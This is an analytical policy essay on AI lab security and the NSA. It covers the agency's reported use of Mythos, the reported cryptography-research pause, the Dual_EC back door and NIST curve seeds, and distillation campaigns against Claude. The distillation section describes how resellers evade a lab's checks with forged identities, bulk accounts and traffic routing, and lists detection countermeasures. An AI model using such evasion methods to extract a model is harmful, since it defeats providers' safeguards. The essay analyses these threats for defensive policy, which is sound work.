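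His list of protections also includes hiding parts of a country's AI projects. That may help them survive an attack, but it makes rivals harder to reassure. A government could instead put its data centers behind thick walls and tell its rivals where they are. This would protect them less, since an attacker would know where to aim, but rivals could count the buildings and see how fast they were growing.

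## The US National Security Agency as protector and user of AI models

A rival judges whether a well-guarded AI project is defensive partly by who helps guard it. In the US, much of that work is going to the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects the government's most sensitive networks and spies on foreign ones. In December 2026, the NSA said it was helping AI labs defend themselves against foreign intelligence services. According to press reports, it had also used Anthropic's Mythos models and asked several labs to stop part of their research. This arrangement ties the protection of AI labs unusually closely to intelligence work, and much of what the public knows about it comes from anonymous sources.

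### One agency with two missions

The NSA has a defensive mission, to protect the networks and codes that the US government uses for military and intelligence secrets, and a mission to collect foreign intelligence. TechCrunch's *NSA said to be readying Anthropic’s Mythos for use in cyber operations* (2026) lists wiretaps, undersea cables and corporate partners among the agency's intelligence sources, and reports that it also carries out cyberattacks on foreign adversaries. Military cyberattacks are formally the job of US Cyber Command, but the same officer heads both organizations, which critics have disputed for years.

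Both missions need the same skills, because looking for flaws in an American network is much like looking for a way into a Chinese one.

The NSA set up an AI Security Center in 2023 to work with companies on protecting American AI from foreign threats. In June 2025, members of the House of Representatives from both parties proposed the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, under which the center would write a playbook for protecting advanced AI from theft by foreign states. The playbook would only offer advice, but by late 2026, if press reports are right, the agency's influence on the labs went well beyond advice.

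### Mythos inside the agency

The NSA began using Mythos during a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs. Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* traces the dispute to negotiations over a $200 million contract in January 2026. The department wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. The department then declared the company a "supply chain risk" and cut it off.

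Axios' *Scoop* (2026) nevertheless reported in April, citing two anonymous sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. Paganini's *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (2026) reports that an explicit exception in the ban allowed the NSA to work with Anthropic.

In June the *Financial Times* reported that about six Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA, helping it to use Mythos and customize it for specialized applications. The newspaper's sources thought the model would be useful for breaking into the networks of countries such as China or Iran. They did not know whether the engineers were helping with live operations or only with setup, but some outlets that repeated the story wrote in their headlines that the NSA was already using Mythos for attacks. The NSA declined to confirm or deny the report, and Anthropic did not respond to TechCrunch.

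The reported uses of Mythos run from plainly defensive to plainly offensive, and the evidence gets weaker along the way.

| Reported use of Mythos | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws in classified US systems during a test | A US official described it |
| Scanning the NSA's own systems | Press reports |
| Looking for flaws in Microsoft's systems | Press reports |
| Adapting the model for break-ins abroad | Anonymous sources; the NSA would not confirm or deny it |
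| Breaking into a foreign network | Unknown, even to the sources |

The first row comes from Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, and the next two come from TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning*. The Microsoft row is the hardest to classify, because the flaws help defenders if the NSA reports them to Microsoft and help attackers if it keeps them secret.

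The NSA had Mythos before the government's main civilian defenders did. A second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published two days after the first, reported that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps American companies and public bodies protect their networks, had no access. A foreign government might conclude that Washington valued the model more for spying than for fixing security flaws, but there are other explanations. Anthropic had briefed CISA on the model, but the Trump administration had spent a year cutting the agency's capacity, and CISA may have been slow to ask for access.

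Access to these models can also end abruptly. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in late June that some NSA units could no longer use that model, though two anonymous sources thought earlier versions might remain available. Such limits would do little to reassure a rival, because the White House can lift them as easily as it imposes them.

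### Spies at the labs

In April, while the NSA was learning to use the labs' models, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told a House committee that Chinese companies and the Communist Party were waging an "escalating campaign to steal and subvert American AI". Mahmood (2026) argued that China relied on such methods because it was short of capital, talent and semiconductors.

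In July, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*). They wanted the intelligence agencies to devote more resources to protecting AI companies. Former intelligence officials are well placed to judge the threat, but they are likely to see their old agencies as the solution.

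### The reported pause in cryptography research

The NSA's two missions conflict directly in cryptography, which protects bank payments, private messages and state secrets. The agency's code breakers benefit from a weakness that nobody else knows about, but the people it protects need everyone to stop using the weak method.

At first Anthropic published what its models found. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither result affected systems in use.

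Other results stayed private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and a Commerce Department testing center that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken encryption, but they believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Among other things, intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work and finish it. The Trump administration asked the labs to pause.

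*US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (Geo News, 2026), a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic had held back such research since October and that Google had nearly stopped its own in November. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the NSA wanted the labs to confine any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. All of these details come from anonymous sources.

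On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed part of the story, announcing that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had promptly reported the findings to the government, consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They announced no pause, and cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

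OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came closer to confirming the request on a podcast the next day. He said the government had rightly taken it upon itself to decide how companies do such sensitive work and "who sees what when". Two days later the NSA denied that it was slowing down advances in technology, in a statement to Axios quoted in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026). That denial does not rule out a request to stop one kind of research, and the quoted passages do not mention cryptography. The request probably happened, since Reuters, Axios and the *New York Times* all had sources for it, but neither the agency nor the labs have said so outright.

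### Restraint or a monopoly

A foreign government could in principle welcome the pause, because fewer people would be looking for ways to read its messages. But under the reported terms, that work would move to a few researchers working alongside the NSA.

Reuters also reported that the NSA was considering stricter rules. People in the AI industry might need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, customers would be less able to use commercial models to find weaknesses, and the NSA would see any significant result first. Reuters could not establish whether these would become formal requirements or who would enforce them.

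The first look matters most for the question of attack and defense. If the NSA learns of a weakness before the people who have to replace the weak method, it can influence how long everyone else stays exposed. The NSA partly eased this worry on December 2, when it publicly urged an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, new methods that rest on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. VandeHei reports that the warning came sooner than even the companies expected. Foreign organizations can follow the same advice, and those that do will be harder for the NSA to spy on.

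However, the labs did not say which methods were weak, and they are withholding how they found the flaws. Withholding these details is reasonable because they would help criminals, but it leaves the NSA knowing more than the owners of vulnerable systems abroad. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and many organizations will take longer. Even then, anyone who recorded encrypted messages before the switch may be able to read them later.

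The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the restrictions would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap applied to cryptography, the pause would already have used up about two thirds of it. But the source may have had an interest in ending the pause, and a general lead in AI is a poor measure of a lead in code breaking.

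American labs employ experts from many countries, who under a clearance requirement would need exemptions or have to leave the work to American colleagues. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to see their own results. A lab that restricted its most sensitive work this way would start to resemble a government laboratory, and a rival would probably treat it as one.

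### The partnership under the four questions

The NSA and the labs exchange several things, and the table applies the four questions to each because the answers differ. "Defender" here includes the US government as well as the lab. The answers are judgments that assume the press reports are broadly right.

| Exchange | Acts only on the defender's own systems and staff? | Separate from attack? | Purpose visible abroad? | Acceptable from a rival? |
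|---|---|---|---|---|
| The NSA warns a lab about spies | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | Yes |
| The NSA scans US government systems with a lab's model | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| The NSA reviews unreleased models | Yes | No | No | Partly |
| The NSA gets a first look at weaknesses in encryption | No | No | No | No |
| A lab's engineers adapt a model for break-ins abroad | No | No | No | No |

Even the NSA's warnings to AI labs are not purely defensive, because the agency learns about foreign spies largely by spying on them. But it would spy on them even if it warned no labs, and a warning gives it no new means of attack.

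The review of unreleased models is harder to judge. VandeHei compares it to a secret regulatory regime and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models. Testing a model before its release can protect people everywhere, including in rival countries, but it also lets the NSA learn what the model can do before other governments have seen it. According to Tom's Hardware, an executive order from around the beginning of June asks companies to offer their most advanced models to the government for 30 days before anyone else gets them. Because the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, those 30 days could give it an advantage over its targets.

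The NSA does not present its two aims as separate. It told Axios that it was helping the labs defend against foreign threats "while simultaneously advancing research that improves national security". This sounds reassuring to an American reader, but a reader in Beijing would notice that the agency did not say whether the research was defensive or offensive.

Nobody has confirmed the *Financial Times* report, but a Chinese planner who read that Anthropic engineers were preparing Mythos for use against Chinese networks would have to prepare for the possibility that it was true. If the report was wrong and the NSA denied it, the planner could not check the denial.

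Americans would react similarly if the roles were reversed. If engineers from a leading Chinese lab worked inside China's intelligence service to prepare a model for hacking targets in the US, few people in Washington would still call the lab a private company. In testimony, Mahmood already treated Chinese companies and the ruling party as partners in one campaign.

### What the NSA can offer that others cannot

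The NSA says foreign intelligence services are "actively targeting" the labs' models, research and people. The partnership's supporters can point out that a lab can study the traffic on its own network but has no sources inside those services, so its private vetting can miss a foreign agent. If the NSA is right about the threat, a lab that refuses the agency's help gives up its best source of warning.

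VandeHei goes further and calls the NSA the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the most advanced models and deal with a sudden crisis in encryption. This may be true in 2026, but partly because of political choices. The government reduced CISA's capacity while the NSA kept tens of thousands of staff and contractors at its headquarters. With more money and some years to recruit, a civilian agency could take over much of the testing, but not the foreign intelligence work.

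A person close to Anthropic also defended the arrangement to the *Financial Times* by arguing that the best way to build a good defense is "to build a good attack". This is reasonable if it means attacking your own systems to find weak points, as in the test on classified networks, but it does not justify helping the NSA break into networks in China or Iran. The same person argued that adversaries would build AI attackers regardless. They may well do so, but the British and German admirals in Jervis's example could each have argued that the other country would build up its fleet regardless.

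### What a lab gives up

The main argument against the partnership is that a rival cannot tell whether the NSA is helping the lab secure its models or the lab is helping the NSA with weapons, because both happen and the NSA keeps the terms secret. A rival that suspects the security around Mythos will then suspect all of the lab's security, even if most of the lab's customers use its models to write software and summarize documents.

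Supplying an intelligence agency could make the lab less secure. A foreign government that had only wanted a copy of the model would also have a reason to disable the original and have its intelligence services target the lab's engineers. Under a policy of mutual sabotage like the one Hendrycks and colleagues proposed, the lab would be a high-priority target.

A lab that accepts the NSA's protection may also find it hard to refuse the agency's requests. If the NSA provides the warnings and helps decide which models the lab may release, the lab has a lot to lose by turning down a request for access or engineers. In its dispute with the Defense Department, Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, which shows that refusal is possible, but it lost a large customer and had to go to court. The reported work at the NSA continued during the dispute.

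### Terms for a narrower partnership

A lab could keep most of the protection without most of what alarms a rival. The four questions suggest roughly these terms.

1. *Warnings flow one way.* The NSA tells the lab which foreign services are targeting it, how they work, which suppliers they have compromised and whether an applicant has worrying connections. A government advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies shows that officials can even give some warnings in public. The lab would have to hand over some information, such as the applicant's name or the records of a break-in. The NSA should use it only for that case and then delete it.

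2. *The NSA gets no model access in return.* It receives no weights, special versions, engineers or early copies. A civilian agency could hold any access the government needs and use it to scan public systems. The terms would have to forbid that agency from passing the access on, since Britain's counterparts to the NSA have said they got Mythos through the civilian AI Security Institute.

3. *Weaknesses go to the people who can fix them.* The lab reports a software flaw to the software's maker no later than it tells the NSA. Flaws in encryption are harder, because no single company can repair them and a careless announcement would help attackers. A civilian standards body such as NIST could receive the finding at the same time as the NSA and decide when to publish it.

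4. *Both sides publish the terms.* They disclose what kinds of information they exchange, how many people take part and which uses the agreement forbids. The warnings themselves stay secret. This costs little security, because a spy who knows that the NSA sends warnings to a lab still doesn't know what is in them.

The second term has the most serious drawback. Mythos reportedly found real flaws in classified American systems, and the NSA knows those systems better than any civilian agency. One compromise would let the agency run a model on isolated American networks, with the lab's software blocking any outside connection. The NSA could still learn from the results how to attack similar systems elsewhere, so this would only partly satisfy the separability criterion.

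These terms would not disarm the NSA either, because it could still buy a model from another company, use one with open weights or build its own attack tools, as it did long before Mythos. The terms would change what a rival can reasonably conclude about a particular lab. They would work better if every leading American lab adopted them, because otherwise a rival would assume that the NSA had moved to another supplier.

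A rival would also have to believe that no secret agreement existed alongside the published one. It could not inspect the NSA, but it could look for leaks in the American press. In 2026 anonymous sources revealed within months that the NSA was using Mythos, that engineers were working inside the agency and that it had asked for the pause. A secret agreement that broke the published terms could leak in the same way, which would embarrass both the lab and the government. Americans would find it much harder to check a similar promise from a Chinese lab, because journalists in China cannot report freely on the country's intelligence services.

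## Separating government cyber defense from espionage and attack

In a narrower partnership with the labs, if the government needed access to AI models, a civilian agency would hold it, and the NSA would only send warnings. The US already has a similar arrangement in cryptography. NIST, the civilian standards agency, publishes the encryption methods that government offices and many companies use, and by law it must consult the NSA about them. Under this arrangement, NIST published a standard in 2006 that probably contained an NSA back door.

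### A random number generator with a probable back door

Encryption depends on secret keys that nobody can guess, so computers make them from unpredictable numbers. Anyone who can predict those numbers can read most of what the keys protect. According to the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review, the NSA contributed a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG to a draft industry standard. NIST published the generator in 2006 as one of four approved options.

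Dual_EC uses two public points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, and a secret number s that changes at every step. Multiplying a point by s gives another point on the curve. This is easy to do, but working backward from the new point to s is practically impossible. At each step the generator does two things:

1. It multiplies Q by s and outputs most of the digits of the new point's first coordinate.
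2. It multiplies P by s and uses the first coordinate of that point as the next s.

The output should therefore reveal nothing about s. But whoever chose the two points may know a number d for which P = dQ. That person can take the point behind the output, sQ, and multiply it by d:

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

The result gives the next secret number, which lets the eavesdropper predict all later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each coordinate, so the eavesdropper has to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is easy for a computer.

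The NSA supplied P and Q without showing how it had chosen them. Cryptographers noticed the danger in 2005, while the standard was still a draft, and patent filings collected in Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG* show that the NSA knew of it by then. In 2006, researchers showed that the output was also slightly biased. Discarding more bits of the output would have removed the bias and made the back door impractical, because each extra bit discarded doubles the number of possibilities to try. The NSA said that no fix was needed, and NIST accepted this.

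NIST let users generate their own points but recommended the NSA's, and it required products to include the NSA's points to pass its official tests. More than 50 tested products contained Dual_EC, and some versions of a software library from the security company RSA used it by default. iTnews' *NIST launches post-NSA review into crypto guidance* relays reports that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in connection with the generator. RSA denied making a secret contract to include a flawed generator.

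In September 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a program to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and influence standards. The *New York Times* mentioned Dual_EC as an example. Nobody outside the NSA has shown that the agency knows d, so the back door remains an inference. *Dual EC*, by Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, says only that the designer could easily have chosen the points to predict all output. Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and one of the seven outside experts, thought it "highly likely" that the NSA had done so.

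### How NIST changed its procedures

Felten concluded that NIST had acted in good faith. Its staff admitted to the experts that they had asked whether Dual_EC contained a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardize a method that could contain one. They had concentrated on the generators they understood best, which used different mathematics. They also did not change the design because the Defense Department was already using it.

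NIST was therefore formally separate from the NSA but relied on its judgment. A 1989 agreement had allowed either agency to take a dispute over planned security methods to cabinet level, and blocked any action until the dispute was resolved. Felten thought this might have effectively given the NSA a veto. A new version in 2010 dropped the provision.

Within days of the 2013 reports, NIST advised against using Dual_EC. It removed the generator from a draft of the standard in April 2014 and, as Project Bullrun records, from the final version in June 2015. In its reply to the review, NIST (2015) promised to publish all comments on its drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbade it. Some of the NSA's earlier feedback was not in the public record. NIST also created an appeals procedure, put another $6 million into cryptography and related work, and began rewriting its agreement with the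 NSA.

The reviewers thought NIST could keep asking the NSA for advice. The NSA had strengthened the inner workings of the Data Encryption Standard in the 1970s and later improved a widely used hash function. But it had also pushed to shorten the encryption standard's keys from 64 bits to 56, which left an attacker with 256 times fewer keys to try. Felten knew of no technical reason for this. NIST can benefit from the NSA's advice only if it employs enough experts of its own to recognize when that advice is bad.

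### The elliptic curves that NSA critics suspected

Felten argued that trusting the NSA over Dual_EC would have been a mistake even if the agency had done nothing wrong, because even the appearance of a back door discourages people from using a standard. A set of elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000 supports his argument.

The NSA also generated those curves. For each one, it fed an arbitrary number, the seed, into a one-way function and derived the curve from the result. Nobody can choose a curve directly this way, but the NSA could have tried a huge number of seeds until one gave a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. It never explained where the seeds came from. Jerry Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, remembered them coming from a joke phrase along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", but nobody could reproduce the seeds from it.

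The discovery of Dual_EC's probable back door made people warier of the NIST curves. Cook (2026) says in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that people were suspicious "not without reason". The outside experts asked NIST to generate new curves in public. NIST knew of no attack on the old curves, but it conceded that there were "legitimate questions" about their origin and began to reconsider the curves.

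Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) settled the question. Claude had worked out that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, which took its starting value from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a prize for the answer, reproduced the result with his own program.

*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains why this clears the NSA of the main suspicion. In 2017, two cryptographers described how the agency could have hidden a weak curve if it could choose among about 2<sup>70</sup> seeds. Even if it could pick any second in those two years, the clock method gave it barely 2<sup>30</sup> seeds, or about a billion, which is about a trillion times too few. The method yields roughly twice as many valid seeds as the NSA used, which remains unexplained, but Valsorda's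 count allows for this.

In both cases outsiders knew only that the NSA had supplied unexplained numbers. The points in Dual_EC were probably rigged, but it took 26 years to establish that the seeds were not. Most cryptographers had trusted the curves anyway because decades of attempts to break them had failed, but Valsorda thinks speculation about the seeds still damaged confidence in sound methods. The NSA could have prevented this with little effort by publishing its procedure in 1997.

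AI labs face the same problem if they install security equipment or software from an intelligence agency. Foreign customers cannot tell whether these products are rigged, and neither can the labs unless they can inspect the designs.

### The NSA's defensive arm

After the Snowden leaks, President Obama appointed a review group of five experts in intelligence and law. Its report, *Liberty and Security in a Changing World* (2013), proposed moving the NSA's defensive arm, the Information Assurance Directorate, into a separate agency of the Defense Department. The group reasoned that people who have found a way into a foreign system may resist a repair that would shut them out. Senior managers also notice a new source of intelligence more readily than an attack that never happened. And the private companies that run most American networks doubted that the NSA was committed to defending them.

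The group recognized that people learn a lot from working on both attack and defense, but thought specialists in each could still cooperate from separate agencies. It would have preferred to move the directorate to the civilian Department of Homeland Security, but gave up the idea because it expected opposition in Congress.

The NSA, by contrast, announced in February 2016 that it would merge its defensive directorate with the one that collected foreign intelligence, saying the two increasingly needed the same skills. In 2019 it created a Cybersecurity Directorate, which gave defense its own leadership again but kept it inside the agency.

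### Keeping or reporting software flaws

Whenever an American agency finds a previously unknown flaw in software, the government has to choose between using it and having it repaired. The White House published the rules for this choice, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in November 2017. The agency submits the flaw to a board made up of intelligence agencies, the military, and civilian departments such as Commerce, Treasury and State. The board considers how many people use the software, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable the flaw is for intelligence. If the government keeps the flaw secret, the board normally reviews the decision within a year.

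The US Vulnerabilities Equities Process gives civilian departments a say in whether the government discloses software flaws, but the NSA runs its secretariat, and some flaws are exempt because of agreements with private sellers or foreign partners. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91 percent of the flaws that went through its own review, but it did not say how long it had used them before disclosing them.

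Keeping a software flaw secret is risky because the tools that exploit it can leak. The NSA reportedly used one flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft only after learning that someone had stolen its tools. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017. In May, the WannaCry ransomware spread through the same flaw to computers without the patch, including many in English hospitals.

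This process covers flaws that the government holds, so a lab whose model finds a flaw can report it directly to the software's maker without a decision from the board. If the NSA finds the flaw with the lab's model, the board, which meets in secret, decides whether to tell the maker.

### Britain, Germany and France

Three European countries have organized the same work differently.

| | Britain | Germany | France |
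|---|---|---|---|
| Main body for cyber defense | National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | National Cybersecurity Agency (ANSSI) |
| Where it belongs | Inside GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency | Under the interior ministry | Under the prime minister |
| Who intercepts foreign communications | GCHQ | BND, the foreign intelligence service | DGSE, the foreign intelligence service |
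| Who can attack foreign networks | National Cyber Force, run by GCHQ and the military | The military, under parliamentary control | Mainly the military |

The NCSC opened in 2016 as the public face of GCHQ's defensive work. It advises companies, helps victims of attacks and can draw directly on what GCHQ's spies learn. Britain also gives its defenders a strong say in whether to disclose software flaws. Under rules GCHQ published in 2018, the default is to disclose them, and the head of the NCSC chairs the committee that handles the hardest cases. But the defenders and the spies all work for GCHQ, and outsiders can't observe their decisions.

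The BSI certifies products, sets security standards and protects the federal government's networks. It began in 1991 as an offshoot of the BND's cipher office, so a country can take its defenders out of a spy agency and keep their expertise. But the BSI is not fully independent, because it reports to the interior ministry, which also oversees the federal police and the domestic intelligence service, and both want to get into suspects' devices. In 2015 the news site netzpolitik.org published documents indicating that the BSI had helped the police develop software to do this.

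ANSSI, the cyber defense agency France founded in 2009, has a cleaner separation because France has deliberately kept it apart from espionage and attack. It answers to the prime minister through an office that coordinates national security. Its staff still meet the military and the intelligence services in a joint center for handling cyber crises, so they can learn about attackers without working for the intelligence services.

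It is hard to show that companies trust the BSI or ANSSI more than the NCSC. The three countries differ in many other ways, and the NCSC has a good reputation despite being part of GCHQ. The case for separation rests mainly on the American experience with NIST and the NSA.

### Active cyber defense

Even a separate defensive body can drift toward attack if the government gives it powers over other people's systems. *Shifting Paradigms in Europe's Approach to Cyber Defence* (2023), from the German research institute SWP, shows that "active cyber defense" ranges from milder measures, such as diverting harmful traffic or taking over internet addresses that criminals use, to breaking into attackers' own servers abroad. Diverting traffic on a country's own networks roughly meets the criterion of reach, but breaking into foreign servers clearly fails it.

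US Cyber Command moved toward the second kind in 2018 with a doctrine called "defend forward", stopping attackers as close to their source as possible. In 2020 it disconnected the Trickbot network of hijacked computers from the servers that controlled it. Britain's National Cyber Force set out principles for such operations in 2023 but gave no concrete examples. That year Germany's first national security strategy ruled out "hackbacks" and promised to review the government's existing powers. A 2023 French law gave ANSSI the fairly mild power to have domain names blocked or redirected when attackers use them.

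Eisenmann (2025), in *The Lawful Losers?*, warns that German cyber operations need so much authorization that an adversary may conclude Germany will not retaliate in time. This is an argument for a capable military command with quicker procedures, not for giving the BSI the power to retaliate.

Cyber Command also sends teams, when invited, to search allies' networks for intruders. By 2023 it had done so more than 50 times in at least 23 countries, and shared what it found. General Aymeric Bonnemaison, then head of France's cyber command, told the French parliament in 2022 that even these missions are aggressive, because the visiting teams need far-reaching access to the host's networks. A lab that invites NSA staff to look for spies on its systems would give them the same kind of access.

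SWP adds a concern that closely resembles the security dilemma. When one country disrupts criminal hackers, they may move on to countries that do not disrupt them, which puts pressure on those countries to adopt the same methods. Australia set up its own disruption unit partly to avoid looking like an easy target.

### What separation costs

A separate body loses some knowledge of attackers. Spies inside a foreign service can learn of a planned break-in, while civilian defenders usually see only the traces afterward. The joint French center reduces this loss, but an intelligence agency may still withhold a warning that would expose its source, even from defenders in the same building.

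The need to duplicate staff may be the larger drawback of separation. Few people can test a frontier model for its ability to break encryption, and many of those who can already work for the NSA or the labs. The labs also reported their progress on cryptography to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. If VandeHei is right that only the NSA could handle an encryption crisis, CAISI is now responsible for a judgment it needs the NSA's help to make, as NIST was with Dual_EC.

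European experience with joint teams also suggests that a new body needs time and practice. Eight EU countries built rapid response teams of 8 to 12 experts who can help other governments. The teams were ready in 2019, but no government called on one until Ukraine did in February 2022, shortly before the Russian invasion.

Separation may also slow warnings. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA briefed the NCSC on the weaknesses the labs had found. The NCSC's technical chief, Ollie Whitehouse, could then confirm publicly that the discovery was valid and posed no immediate threat. The NCSC is easy for the NSA to brief because it is part of GCHQ, which has exchanged intelligence with the NSA for decades. The case does not prove that a civilian body would have waited longer, since the NSA may have briefed other allies in private.

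The NSA can send urgent warnings straight to a lab, because a delay of a few hours matters when a spy is inside the lab's network. Slower work such as standards, model tests and inspections goes through a civilian body, since the same delay hardly matters for a standard that people will use for 20 years.

### An arrangement for AI labs

The French model would suit AI labs best, provided that the civilian body employs enough experts. The French agency, ANSSI, reports to neither the intelligence services nor the police, but it is in regular contact with the people who know most about attackers. In the US, CAISI could test models, NIST could set security standards for labs, and CISA, a civilian agency, could help labs respond to break-ins. Vetting would remain an exception to this civilian approach, because it depends on secret intelligence files.

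Dual_EC supports the condition that the civilian body have its own expertise, because being separate from the NSA did not help NIST when it deferred to the NSA. The curve seeds support a rule that the civilian body should accept nothing from an intelligence agency without a published account of how the agency made it. The rule would cover advice on which locks or ciphers to use, but not tips about particular spies.

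These cases are weaker evidence about how rival governments would react. They show that an agency with a dual role loses the trust of cryptographers, companies and customers, most of them in friendly countries. None of them shows a hostile government feeling less threatened because its rival separated cyber defense from espionage and attack. A Chinese planner would assume that the president can order CAISI to hand over whatever the NSA wants, so a separate agency would reassure China only if a law forbade such transfers and the courts or Congress enforced it.

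CAISI would also need years to hire its own specialists. Until then it could borrow some from the NSA, but they would take what they learned about a lab's models back to their old jobs. Borrowing them for several years and barring them from returning directly to offensive work would limit this, but it would also make the posts harder to fill, since few specialists would want to give up their careers to take one.

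## Detecting distillation by watching a model's users

AI labs do some intelligence work themselves, so separating civilian agencies from spies would not remove all of it from AI security. While looking for distillers, who train their own models on Claude's answers, Anthropic traced tens of thousands of customer accounts to Chinese competitors in 2026, and some of those accounts to individual researchers.

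### How a distillation campaign works

A developer can use a stronger model to improve its own in several ways. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes four:

- The developer asks the stronger model for examples, such as solved programming tasks, and trains its own model to imitate them.
- It gets the stronger model to write out its reasoning step by step. This reasoning is valuable training data, so many labs hide it.
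- It has the stronger model remove errors and duplicates from data it already owns.
- It uses the stronger model as a grader. Its own model attempts a hard problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that got good marks.

Distillation is often legitimate. Labs distill their own large models into cheaper ones, and academics distill commercial models for research. Anthropic objects to competitors who disguise themselves and break its terms of service. It does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so developers in China buy access from resellers known as transfer stations.

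*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) describes how the resellers get around a lab's checks. They open accounts in bulk, supply foreign phone numbers and forge identity documents. If a forgery fails, their agents recruit people in low-income countries to pass the check in person. Chinese customers pay 70 to 90 percent less than the official price, partly because some transfer stations also sell logs of their customers' requests and Claude's answers to Chinese AI companies. A student asking for homework help can therefore end up producing training data, and a company can distill Claude without querying it.

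CNAS sorts the clues available to a lab into four kinds: what customers ask, who they claim to be, where they connect from and how they behave over time. Transfer stations can disguise most of this by using bought accounts, routing traffic through many countries and mixing distillation with ordinary requests. They can't hide the content of the requests, because the model has to process it, so a lab that wants to catch distillers ends up relying on the most private information its customers give it.

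### The accusations of 2026

The most detailed accusation appeared in February, in Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them and DeepSeek for about 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. OpenAI and Google reported similar campaigns the same month, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*.

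The White House responded on April 23 with a memorandum, NSTM-4. In the passage CNAS quotes, the White House blamed foreign entities, mainly in China, for "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems". The government promised to share information with American labs, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. Uren was unimpressed that the government had committed to exploring measures rather than taking any.

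Anthropic says operators linked to Alibaba had begun an even larger campaign the day before. In June it told US lawmakers that the operators had made 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts in 45 days. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer can easily exceed, so examining accounts one at a time would have revealed little. In September Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, as ThePrint reports, and said it had disrupted campaigns by seven Chinese labs.

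That month three American agencies made their own accusation, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and thought the Chinese government probably knew. The six companies had allegedly extracted billions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, since late 2024. The agencies described this as a threat to US technological leadership and recommended that American labs:

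1. detect suspicious prompts, accounts and networks, for instance by looking for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance;
2. subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, so that the answers are less useful for training;
3. compare their findings with those of other labs, cloud companies and resellers.

Just Security proposes penalties that would start with export restrictions on the Chinese labs and move to full financial sanctions if they don't stop. It warns that China could retaliate by withholding critical minerals. According to Uren, the Trump administration held back in mid-June from putting more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

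Outsiders can check little of the evidence. Anthropic published its conclusions but not the account records behind them, and it included no response from the three companies it accused in February. The agencies' dates can't all be right, because they list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

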